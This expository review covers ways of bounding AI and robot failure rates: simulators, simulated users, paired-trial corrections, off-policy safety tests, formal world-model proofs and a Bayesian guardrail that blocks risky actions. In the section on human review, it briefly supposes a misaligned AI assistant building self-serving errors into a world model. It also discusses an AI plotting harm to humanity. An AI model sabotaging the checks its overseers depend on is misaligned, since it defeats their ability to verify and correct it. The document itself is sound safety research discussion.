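*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether video models produce every possible outcome and whether they produce each one at the right frequency. For each of 50 scenes, the researchers gave 11 models the same starting picture and instruction 50 times. In 25 scenes, such as coin tosses and spinning wheels, the true odds are known, so they could measure the total variation distance between those odds and each model's results. In the other 25, such as flipping a bottle, only the possible outcomes are known, so they counted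 how many of them appeared. The table shows five of the models.

| Video model | Average distance from the true odds | Share of possible outcomes produced |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super I2V | 0.205 | 55.2% |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.242 | 48.7% |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.301 | 71.7% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.354 | 41.8% |
| HappyHorse | 0.431 | 47.1% |

A model that makes a fair coin land heads 70% of the time would have a distance of 0.2. Cosmos, which had the smallest distance, produced little more than half of the possible outcomes in the other scenes. LTX-2.3 produced the most outcomes, but its odds were much further off. Its averages are also less reliable because they leave out scenes where fewer than 20 of the 50 videos had a readable result, which were 76% of its scenes with known odds.

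Chance does not explain the wrong odds. The distance averaged 0.312 over all 11 models, whereas a perfect simulator with the same number of videos would almost always have averaged below 0.093. Doubling the number of videos barely changed the distances. The missing outcomes are harder to interpret, because if an outcome has a 1% chance in reality, even a perfect simulator has a 61% chance of not producing it in 50 videos.

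These distances are very large for a guarantee. If a world model were this far off in a safety test, the additive bound would allow the real failure rate to exceed the simulated one by at least 20 percentage points, even for the best of the 11 models.

Pu and colleagues also tried to correct the odds by retraining one of the models. They trained five versions on videos with different shares of left-falling pencils. A pencil standing on its tip should fall left half the time, and one that already leans left should always fall left. The version trained with 20% left-falling pencils came closest to the right odds for the upright pencil, but its leaning pencil fell right half the time. In the version trained with 80%, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also fell left almost every time. Retraining changed how often pencils fell left overall, but the model didn't learn how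 the odds depend on the pencil's starting position. A safety test needs a model that gets this dependence right, because a system's failures are usually concentrated in certain situations.

### Simulated users

Developers of customer-service agents often test them on simulated users, which are language models that play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) checked this practice by having 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A developer who relied on the simulated user with the highest success rate would have estimated the agent's failure rate at 22.2%, when it was 36.4% with people.

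Most of the simulated users were too easy to deal with. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as the customer were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated users also tended to give more details at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. Better general models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people made the agent look worse than it did with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to trouble following the task instructions. In a small experiment, the researchers told a simulated user to behave more like the people in the study. Some of its habits improved, but its predictions of the agent's success got worse.

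The failure criterion was a separate source of error. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers aren't always the better judges, since they may not know whether the agent broke a company rule. Even with a perfectly realistic simulated user, researchers would still have to decide which conversations to count as failures.

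In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined how the errors vary with difficulty. They chose 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. The simulated success rate therefore averages 50%, close to the 45.2% measured with people in the United States, but the averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. The average error over the six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

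Some of this error may come from how the researchers picked the tasks. If the agent's true success rate with simulated users on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the hardest group. In both studies, the people were playing customers from written instructions, and real customers may differ from them too.

Simulations of whole populations are even harder to check. Governments could use them to forecast the effects of a new law, but a paired trial needs a real outcome, and a law that nobody passes has none. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that this rules out the usual way of validating predictions, and propose three conditions for using such simulations:

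- Governments should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, because the historical data about these groups reflects past discrimination.
- The people whose behavior is simulated should help to choose the scenarios, assumptions and measures of success.
- Identifiable people should be accountable for each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

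The last condition seems especially sensible, since a government that wants a certain answer has a strong reason to accept a simulator that gives it. But a simulation could meet all three conditions and still be wrong. Missing outcomes are also not always as serious a problem as the paper suggests, because a government can sometimes try a program in a few towns first and compare the results with the forecast. This would test the simulation only for those towns, however.

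### When the system or the place changes

A paired trial measures the gap for one system in one setting, and a new system can have a very different gap in the same simulator. In SIMPLER, one policy never succeeded at a task when the simulated robot arm had its default colors, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with more realistic ones. Another policy was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that a third policy did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink, but had a high success rate on the real robot. An engineer who had measured the gap on other policies would probably have rejected this one, even though it was good. Accepting a new policy that is safe only in the simulator would be more dangerous.

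SIMPLER's good early results did not carry over to a later study either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests three simulators on five newer policies, with 1,115 real runs on a different robot. SIMPLER's correlation averaged 0.402, compared with 0.924 in the original study, while the best of the three simulators averaged 0.785. The robot, tasks and policies had all changed, so it is unclear which change mattered most. With only five policies, a single measured correlation of 0.4 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.95.

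Rankings may carry over better than success rates. The same study replaced a simulated banana with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog, which changed the policies' success rates but not their order. Someone choosing between policies could probably reuse the earlier result, while someone making a claim about failure rates would need new trials. Methods that use paired data to correct a simulator's estimates also need new trials for each system, since a correction measured on one may be wrong for the next.

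When the simulated setting differs from the real one, even the ranking of robots can be wrong. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares robots that use different vision networks. Their real-world performance had a correlation of 0.895 with their performance in a simulation of the same tasks and setup, but −0.475 with their scores on a general simulated benchmark, where robots that did better in the real world tended to score worse.

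The error of simulated users depends on which people they simulate. Seshadri and colleagues found that the average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for the first. A company that had checked its simulated users only against the first group would have expected little more than half the actual error for the second.

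## Guarantees that combine simulation with real data

A tester can use paired trials to measure a simulator's error and correct its estimates, as the SureSim method does. The corrected estimate has a margin of error that stays valid however bad the simulator is, although a worse simulator makes the margin wider. Dejavu uses a simulator only to train a new policy, and tests that policy on real data from an older one. Simulation-gap functions put an upper limit on a model's error in every state.

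### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A policy's real average score equals its simulated average plus the difference between the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the two parts separately. The tester runs $n$ cases both in reality and in the simulator, and another $N$ in the simulator alone. If $Y_i$ is the real score in case $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the basic version of the estimate is

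$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

The first term averages to the simulated mean, and the second to the real mean minus the simulated mean. The simulated mean cancels, so the estimate equals the real mean on average, however inaccurate the simulator is. Even a simulator that returned random numbers would only make the estimate noisier.

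Suppose a robot succeeds in 78% of 10,000 simulated cases. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds in both the simulator and reality 34 times, only in the simulator 6 times, only in reality once, and in neither 9 times. It therefore succeeds in 80% of these 50 cases in the simulator and 70% in reality, so the correction is −10 percentage points and the estimated real-world success rate is 68%. This is slightly below 70% because, judging by the simulator, the 50 cases were a little easier than average.

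The standard error of this estimate is about 5.1 points, compared with 6.5 for the 50 real results alone. Without a simulator, a tester would need about 81 real trials to do as well. The number of trials saved depends on how much the difference $Y_i - f_i$ varies from case to case, not on its average size. A simulator that overrates the robot by exactly 30 points in every case is therefore as useful as a perfect one. If a simulator gets the average right but predicts failures in the wrong cases, it doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

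SureSim's statistical method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses a machine-learning model's predictions where SureSim uses a simulator. In every application tested in that paper, the interval that used the predictions without correcting their errors missed the true value. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, assuming only that the scores lie in a known range and that the cases are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

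Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They used 60 paired trials at a time and up to 2,100 extra simulations, at a 90% confidence level. They evaluated two policies. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. They tested the second, a general-purpose policy called π0, with objects in four starting positions and then in only the three easier ones.

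| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The variance fell by nearly half, which in a large sample would cut the number of real trials needed by nearly half. The actual reduction was smaller, probably because the corrected scores have a wider possible range than the real ones, and an interval valid for small samples must allow for that.

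In the test where simulation didn't help, π0 almost always succeeded, with an average real score of 0.98. The few real failures did not match the simulated ones, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. This is discouraging for safety claims, because people usually want guarantees for systems that seldom fail.

The study only approximately met the assumption of independent draws. The researchers had digital copies of about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated objects from an existing library, after removing unsuitable ones. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the copies but 0.772 on the library objects. The formula treats this difference as chance and gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. If the library objects are in fact harder, the estimate is nearly 0.05 too low, and the guarantee doesn't cover this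 kind of error.

If the simulator predicts poorly, a tester can give it less weight by multiplying the simulated scores by a factor estimated from the paired trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can do worse than real data alone in small samples, because the tester has to estimate the simulator's quality from the same few trials. Earlier work had said that it always does better. For normally distributed scores, the method improves on real data alone only if the correlation between simulated and real scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is about 0.13 for 60 trials and 0.24 for 20. The paper also shows that the simplest version of the method tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

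Other researchers have already used the same estimator for delicate robot tasks in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). But in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) point out that the accuracy of such methods doesn't keep pace with the amount of simulation. With 60 paired trials, SureSim's interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 extra simulations. Mahboob and colleagues instead use a varied set of simulators to decide how much weight each real trial should get. This can beat a plain average, but only if the weights reduce variance enough to more than offset the bias they introduce. A later note by Chen and Weng, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), combines the idea with confidence limits that hold no matter when the tester stops.

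### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

SureSim needs real trials of the policy under test, which is a problem if that policy might be dangerous. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes Dejavu, which avoids such trials. The developer already has a safe policy in use and trains a candidate replacement in a simulator. Dejavu then uses real episodes controlled by the old policy to estimate how the candidate would have done.

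To do this, it gives each episode an importance weight, which is how many times more likely the episode would have been under the candidate. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$ the same for the candidate, and $T$ the real world's transition probabilities. The weight is

$$\prod_t \frac{\tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

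The unknown $T$ cancels because both policies would act in the same world. This leaves only the two policies' probabilities, which the developer can compute exactly. By contrast, a density ratio between a simulator and reality has to be estimated or assumed.

Suppose a warehouse robot takes a short route on 80% of its trips and a long one on 20%. In 1,000 trips it has 16 collisions on the short route and 2 on the long one, a rate of 1.8%. A candidate would take the short route 60% of the time and the long one 40%. The weights are 0.75 for short trips and 2 for long ones, so the candidate's estimated rate is

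$$\frac{16 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 2}{1000} = 1.6\%.$$

This calculation does not use the simulator. If the simulator was badly wrong, the candidate will probably do badly on the real data and the old policy will stay in place, so the developer loses time but takes no extra risk.

The developer wants to replace the old policy as soon as there is enough evidence. But checking an ordinary confidence limit after every episode and stopping at the first good result would pass unsafe candidates too often. Dejavu's test avoids this by imagining a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets that the candidate's average cost is below the safety limit. If the average is actually at or above the limit, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check at any time and deploy the candidate once the capital reaches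 20, with at most a 5% chance of deploying an unsafe one.

The familiar figure of 299 clean tests is the special case in which a gambler stakes as much as possible. To test whether a failure rate is below 1%, the gambler multiplies the capital by $1/0.99$ after every clean test and loses everything at the first failure, so the capital passes 20 on the 299th clean test. Dejavu allows at most half that stake. At that limit, a failure loses half the capital instead of all of it, but reaching 20 takes 595 clean tests.

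If every test had a 5% risk of error, a developer who kept updating the policy indefinitely would eventually deploy an unsafe one. Tangri and Calliess limit the chance of this ever happening to 10%, with 2.5% for the initial policy and 7.5% for all later tests combined. Half of the 7.5% is available at the start, another sixth of it after the first replacement, then a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 7.5%.

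The shrinking shares alone would make later tests increasingly hard to pass. But when a candidate passes, Dejavu adds that test's allowance to the next test's. It can reuse the allowance because either the candidate was safe and the test made no error, or the candidate was unsafe and the error that the budget allows for has already happened. After a long run of passes, each test can use an error rate of about 4.8%.

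### How Dejavu performed, and what it assumes

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that steers around hazards, and a small grid with icy squares. In each task, a second simulator with different settings stood in for the real world. For example, the runner's motors were 10 to 30% stronger than in the training simulator, and on the grid a move succeeded 30 to 40% of the time instead of 50%. The researchers deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic.

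Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance on all three tasks, with 20 runs of each, and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An older method that also tests candidates on logged data hardly improved on its initial policy. The penalty method of As and colleagues was safe too, but it earned less and needed tuning for each task. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most but often broke the cost limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% allowance, since even 20 runs without a failure would support only an allowance of about 14%.

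The guarantee assumes that the candidate behaves much like the old policy. The weights multiply over an episode, so they can become huge. Dejavu assumes they never exceed a cap, which is about 2.7 in the experiments. This assumption is very restrictive. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses them 52% and 48% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the weight exceeds the cap in about 8% of episodes.

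Dejavu reduces any weight above the cap to the cap, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The retained mass, a diagnostic, would be 1 if the assumption held. It averaged 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the steering task and 0.98 for the grid, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to any of them. If the cap had removed 20% of the weight at every step, the test could have underestimated the runner's cost by up to 20, when the limit was 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the cap removes the most weight in later steps, which contribute little to the total.

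The old policy must also act partly at random, with some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. If a car's current software never brakes late, a log of its trips contains no evidence about the results of braking late.

Another assumption, which developers may find inconvenient, is that they do not use the current policy's real data to train or choose the candidate, or react to the results of tests on that data. So they cannot recalibrate the simulator on that data and then test the new candidate on it. They can recalibrate the simulator on data from earlier policies. After a refusal, they can also reuse the current data to test another candidate, as long as they trained it without that data.

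Above all, a safe policy must already be running in the real environment, so Dejavu cannot certify a first deployment. Unless the developer knows from the initial policy's design that it is safe, they have to test it in the real world, as Tangri and Calliess did with 256 episodes in two of their tasks. Such testing carries the risk that simulation was supposed to avoid. A company that already runs delivery robots could use the method to update their software, but the HAKUTO-R team could not have used it because they had no earlier lander whose data they could reweight.

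### Limiting a model's error in every state

A simulation-gap function gives a limit on a model's error for each state and action. If $f(x,u)$ is the next state that the model predicts from state $x$ and action $u$, and $\hat f(x,u)$ is the true next state, then the function $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat f(x,u) - f(x,u)\right| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

for every $x$ and $u$, with a separate limit for each component of the state, such as position or speed. An engineer can then design a controller that works for every next state within $\gamma$ of the prediction. This is an uncertainty set whose size varies with the situation. The errors need not build up over many steps, because the controller observes the true state after each one and corrects its course.

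In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) measure the simulator's error at many closely spaced states and actions and train a neural network to output a bound above all the measurements. To cover the points in between, they assume that the error changes at a limited rate. For example, if it can change by at most 2 cm for each centimeter the robot moves, and no state is more than 1 cm from a measured one, the bound needs an extra 2 cm.

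These margins can be large. In one of the paper's examples, a wheeled robot moves at most 0.3 m per step, and its formula gives a margin of about 0.2 m for unmeasured points, on top of a fitted error of up to 0.11 m. The number of measurements needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million measurements. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need $10^{28}$ measurements.

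The 2025 paper compares a simple mathematical model with a more detailed simulator, rather than with reality as its title implies, and leaves real measurements to future work. In that simulator, the robot reached the target under a controller designed with the gap function and hit an obstacle under one designed without it.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* also uses a detailed simulator as "reality", but allows for randomness in it. An earlier gap function that ignored randomness led to 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs of a small robot, and the new one led to none. The paper's 95.95% guarantee is the confidence that the function covers the simulator's *average* next state, not the probability that a run is safe, because individual runs can stray from the average. The proof also seems to limit the chance of error at each state separately,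 so the confidence that the function is right in every state at once may be lower.

The assumption about the rate of change is reasonable for a robot rolling over a flat floor, but doubtful when something happens suddenly, such as a wheel losing its grip or an object catching in a screw hole, as with OpenAI's robot hand. Both papers estimate the rate from data, and an estimate from widely spaced data points can miss a sudden jump between them.

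### Real data, and what happens when conditions change

| Method | What it limits | "Reality" in the experiments | Real data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SureSim | One policy's average score | A physical robot arm | Paired trials of that policy, 60 in the tests |
| Dejavu | The average cost of every policy deployed | A simulator with altered settings | Episodes from a safe older policy, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per run in the tests |
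| Simulation-gap functions | A model's error in every state | A more detailed simulator | Measurements across all states and actions |

SureSim needs the fewest real trials, but they must be of the new policy. Dejavu needs far more, though a company may already collect them in its normal operations. To measure a gap function, an engineer would have to put the real system into every kind of state, including dangerous ones, such as a car skidding at high speed. That is presumably why both papers took their measurements in a simulator.

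All three datasets describe conditions when they were collected. If a warehouse starts handling a new type of package, SureSim's correction of −10 points may be wrong for that type, and the tester needs new paired trials. Extra simulations of the new packages don't help, because nobody has measured the simulator's error on them.

Changing conditions are a bigger problem for Dejavu because its guarantee is meant to last indefinitely. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that they assume fixed conditions and independent episodes, while many real systems run continuously in changing surroundings. If someone polishes the warehouse floor, the logged episodes no longer show how the candidate would behave. The old policy may no longer be safe either, which would leave the developer without a safe policy to return to.

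A gap function is more robust to some changes. It holds in every state, so it remains valid if some states become more common, as when the warehouse gets busier. But if the robot's wheels wear down, its movements change and the measured errors are out of date.

### Claims of one failure in a million

If a simulator omits the only event that makes the system fail, such as a flooded road, the simulated results are perfect and give no information about how common that event is. A method that is valid for every possible simulator therefore still needs about three million real trips to certify a one-in-a-million failure rate. A claim based on fewer real trips requires an assumption about what the simulator can miss, such as a limit on the density ratio.

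When failures are rare, even a good simulator can make SureSim's estimates less precise. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 trials, and the simulator predicts 80% of these failures but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other trials. The simulator is right about 99% of the time, but its false alarms outnumber the real failures ten to one, so the difference between real and simulated results has about ten times the variance of the real results alone. With the best possible weight on the simulator, it saves about 6% of the real trials. Without such a weight, at one failure in a million, a simulator would have to give false alarms less than once in a million trials to help at all.

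Dejavu would need even more real episodes, about 16 million without a failure, assuming a 5% risk of error, the same cap on weights and a penalty of 1 for each failed episode. But these could come from a policy already in use, so a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would collect them in a little over five months. Conditions would have to stay almost perfectly constant throughout, because a change that affects one trip in 1,000, such as the arrival of winter, could raise the failure rate by up to 0.001, a thousand times the claimed limit.

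A gap function that limits only the average next state cannot rule out such rare events. If a robot jerks a meter to one side once in a million steps, its average next position changes by a thousandth of a millimeter.

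## Formal proofs about a model of the world

A tester who samples trips can easily miss a failure that happens once in a million trips. A mathematical proof can cover every possible trip, but only if someone has first described mathematically everything that can happen on one. Engineers already prove properties of aircraft controllers this way. Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems that are too capable or too dangerous to certify by testing.

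### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The term is broader here than for the video models described earlier, and includes models written by hand. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, much like a simulator's failure criterion. A verifier program tries to show that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Each of the AI's outputs takes effect only if the verifier approves it.

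For a company that makes DNA to order, the world model would describe how molecules cause disease, and the specification would set a maximum risk of harm. The verifier would approve a sequence only if it could show that the risk was below that maximum.

A successful proof shows that in every world the model allows, the system violates the specification with probability at most $p$. In the simplest case $p$ is zero, but it can be larger. Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification, made this point in reply to critics who thought the framework promised a failure rate of 0%.

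Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Tests in randomly varied scenarios are grade 3. A strong guarantee needs at least grade 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. At grade 9 it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. They also grade world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

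| Grade | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited |
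| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

The learned video models that misjudged coin tosses would be grade 1. Grade 5 has limited use because few useful specifications can hold in every possible world. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a program rejects every wrong password. Even grade 4 leaves gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physics alone.

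### What a proof removes and what it leaves

Suppose a developer proves that a robot never falls in the world model. The simulated failure rate is then exactly zero, instead of "below 1% with 95% confidence". The additive bound becomes

$$e_{\text{real}} \le 0 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The proof removes the sampling error that comes from testing only some cases, but it doesn't reduce the model's error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula equivalent to the earlier per-step bound. With a model error of 0.001 per step, the formula still allows the robot to fall in up to 63% of real thousand-step episodes.

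The multiplicative bound is much more useful for proofs, because any finite $C$ times zero is zero. If the model includes every event that can happen, a proof of zero failures holds however wrong the model's probabilities are. For example, a proof that a car never crashes on ice holds whether ice is rare or present on one trip in twenty. Tests that find no failures cannot give this assurance. But the proof does not cover events the model omits, such as flooded roads.

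A model can list what might happen without giving probabilities. For example, a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s might brake at anywhere from 1 to 4 m/s², depending on the floor. Its stopping distance is between 0.5 and 2 m, so if it always keeps 2 m clear ahead, it provably never hits a stationary object. The proof doesn't depend on how common each type of floor is. If a spill reduces the braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 4 m and the proof no longer applies. An engineer can widen the range to include spills, but the robot then has to keep 4 m clear everywhere, and may be unable to use narrow aisles.

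Researchers call a model like this a sound overapproximation. It allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps much that can't. The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI is largely about whether anyone can build such a model for important problems without it allowing so much that no useful system passes verification.

### Physical detail, people and missing data

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the strong guarantees advocates of formal verification hope for are out of reach in the near term. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail, but nobody had proved anything about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions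 have failed, so eliminating every software failure would still leave about 40% of them failing. The HAKUTO-R lander crashed even though its filter apparently worked as designed, so a proof that its software followed the design would not have prevented the crash.

Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person is to fully simulate both over years of simulated time. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

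Nora Ammann, who contributed to the original paper, replies that a safety proof does not need such precision (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). Ammann proposes checking each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Each check involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Because the test overapproximates the risk, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

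This is a good answer to the claim that a proof needs a simulated body, but it covers only one route to harm, and an overapproximation is sound only if its designers have thought of every route. Dickson mentions another route, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into a human cell's DNA. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

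People are also difficult to model. Dickson points out that to prove a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, a developer would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest allowing each person a set of possible behaviors and proving safety for all of them. A self-driving car could then assume that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, but a car that always acted on this assumption could hardly use a busy street.

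The two sides largely agree that the method doesn't suit chatbots. Ammann considers natural language too open-ended for it, and also excludes problems that depend on individual choices that don't average out. Ammann sees better candidates in electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well. Limiting the method to such systems makes the proposal more credible, but leaves out much of what people use the most capable AI systems for.

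Dickson's third concern is missing data, since even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the world. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that exact starting conditions matter only for exact predictions. A proof for a delivery robot can cover every load from 0 to 50 kg without requiring the exact weight, but someone still has to make sure that no load exceeds 50 kg.

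Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects to the framework more generally: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Instead of showing that the AI is safe, the developer has to show that the world model is accurate. That is true, but moving the problem can be worthwhile if the model is easier to check than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Whether this reasoning carries over to another application depends on whether the rules governing it are as simple and well known as those of chess.

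Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity only if the world were predictable enough to model accurately. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's understanding of the world might also be in a form that no human can audit.

### Human review and fallback controllers

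Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but doubts that it will help much with modeling until it is superhuman. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of the world model before then, and to look for surprising consequences of the model that reveal mistakes. People would still review the whole model, because a misaligned assistant could build in errors that suit it. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, this review is likely to become the bottleneck.

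A reviewer also has to know that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson doubts that this is possible without intensive inspections, since a real machine can have manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that they work only if people can trust the hardware.

If the world model turns out to be wrong during use, a fallback may still prevent harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI when the model's predictions fail, with a backup system for machines, such as cars, that are unsafe to simply switch off. Ammann describes a design in which a capable but unpredictable controller runs alongside a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a state from which the cautious controller can bring it to safety, not that the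 capable controller is always safe. If the verifier cannot show this, the cautious controller takes over at once.

Proofs over a few steps are much easier to produce, and fresh observations stop small errors from building up. But short proofs don't reduce the total risk of an error that is disastrous on its own, because a hundred ten-step guarantees in a row allow as much risk as one thousand-step guarantee. The verifier also relies on the world model to determine which states are recoverable.

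### Limiting harm with many weighted theories

Developers can use many world models instead of relying on one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a guardrail that does this, calling the models theories. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As observations arrive, a theory gains weight if it gave them a higher probability than the other theories did. For any action the AI proposes, each theory gives a probability of harm.

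Averaging these probabilities by weight can hide a serious danger. Suppose one theory has 99.99% of the weight and predicts no harm, while another has 0.01% and predicts a 50% chance of harm. The average risk is only 0.005%, but if the second theory is true, the real risk is 50%.

Bengio and colleagues look for a limit that holds whichever theory is true. Let $w_0$ be the true theory's prior weight and $w_t$ its weight after $t$ observations. By Bayes' rule,

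$$\frac{1}{w_t} = \frac{1}{w_0}\sum_i P(i)\,\frac{P_i(\text{data})}{P_*(\text{data})},$$

where $P(i)$ is the prior weight of theory $i$, $P_i(\text{data})$ is the probability it gives to the observations, and $P_*(\text{data})$ is the probability that the true theory gives them. Because the data really come from the true theory, each ratio averages at most 1, and so $1/w_t$ averages at most $1/w_0$. It behaves like the capital of the gambler in Dejavu's test, who cannot expect to profit from fair bets. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So with confidence $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta w_0$.

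The limit on harm follows in one line. If $h_i$ is the probability of harm under theory $i$, and $h_*$ the probability under the true theory, then

$$h_* = \frac{w_t h_*}{w_t} \le \frac{\max_i\, P(i \mid \text{data})\,h_i}{\delta\,w_0}.$$

If the true theory has a prior weight of one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 5%, the denominator is 0.00005. In the example above, the largest product of weight and harm is 0.0001 × 0.5, which is also 0.00005. The limit is therefore 100%, which rules nothing out. If the true theory had a smaller prior weight, the formula would give more than 100%.

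The guardrail can get a better limit from a shortlist of theories. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w_0$, the true theory always stays on the shortlist, again with confidence $1-\delta$. In that case, the real risk is at most the highest risk that any theory on the shortlist predicts. The highest predicted risk in the example is 50%, so the guardrail would block the action.

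### What the limit requires of the true theory

The developer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true, and so needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. If the prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, a theory 1,000 bits long has a weight of about $10^{-301}$. An $\alpha$ smaller than that would keep almost every theory that the data have not ruled out completely. At least one would probably predict harm from any action, so the AI could do nothing.

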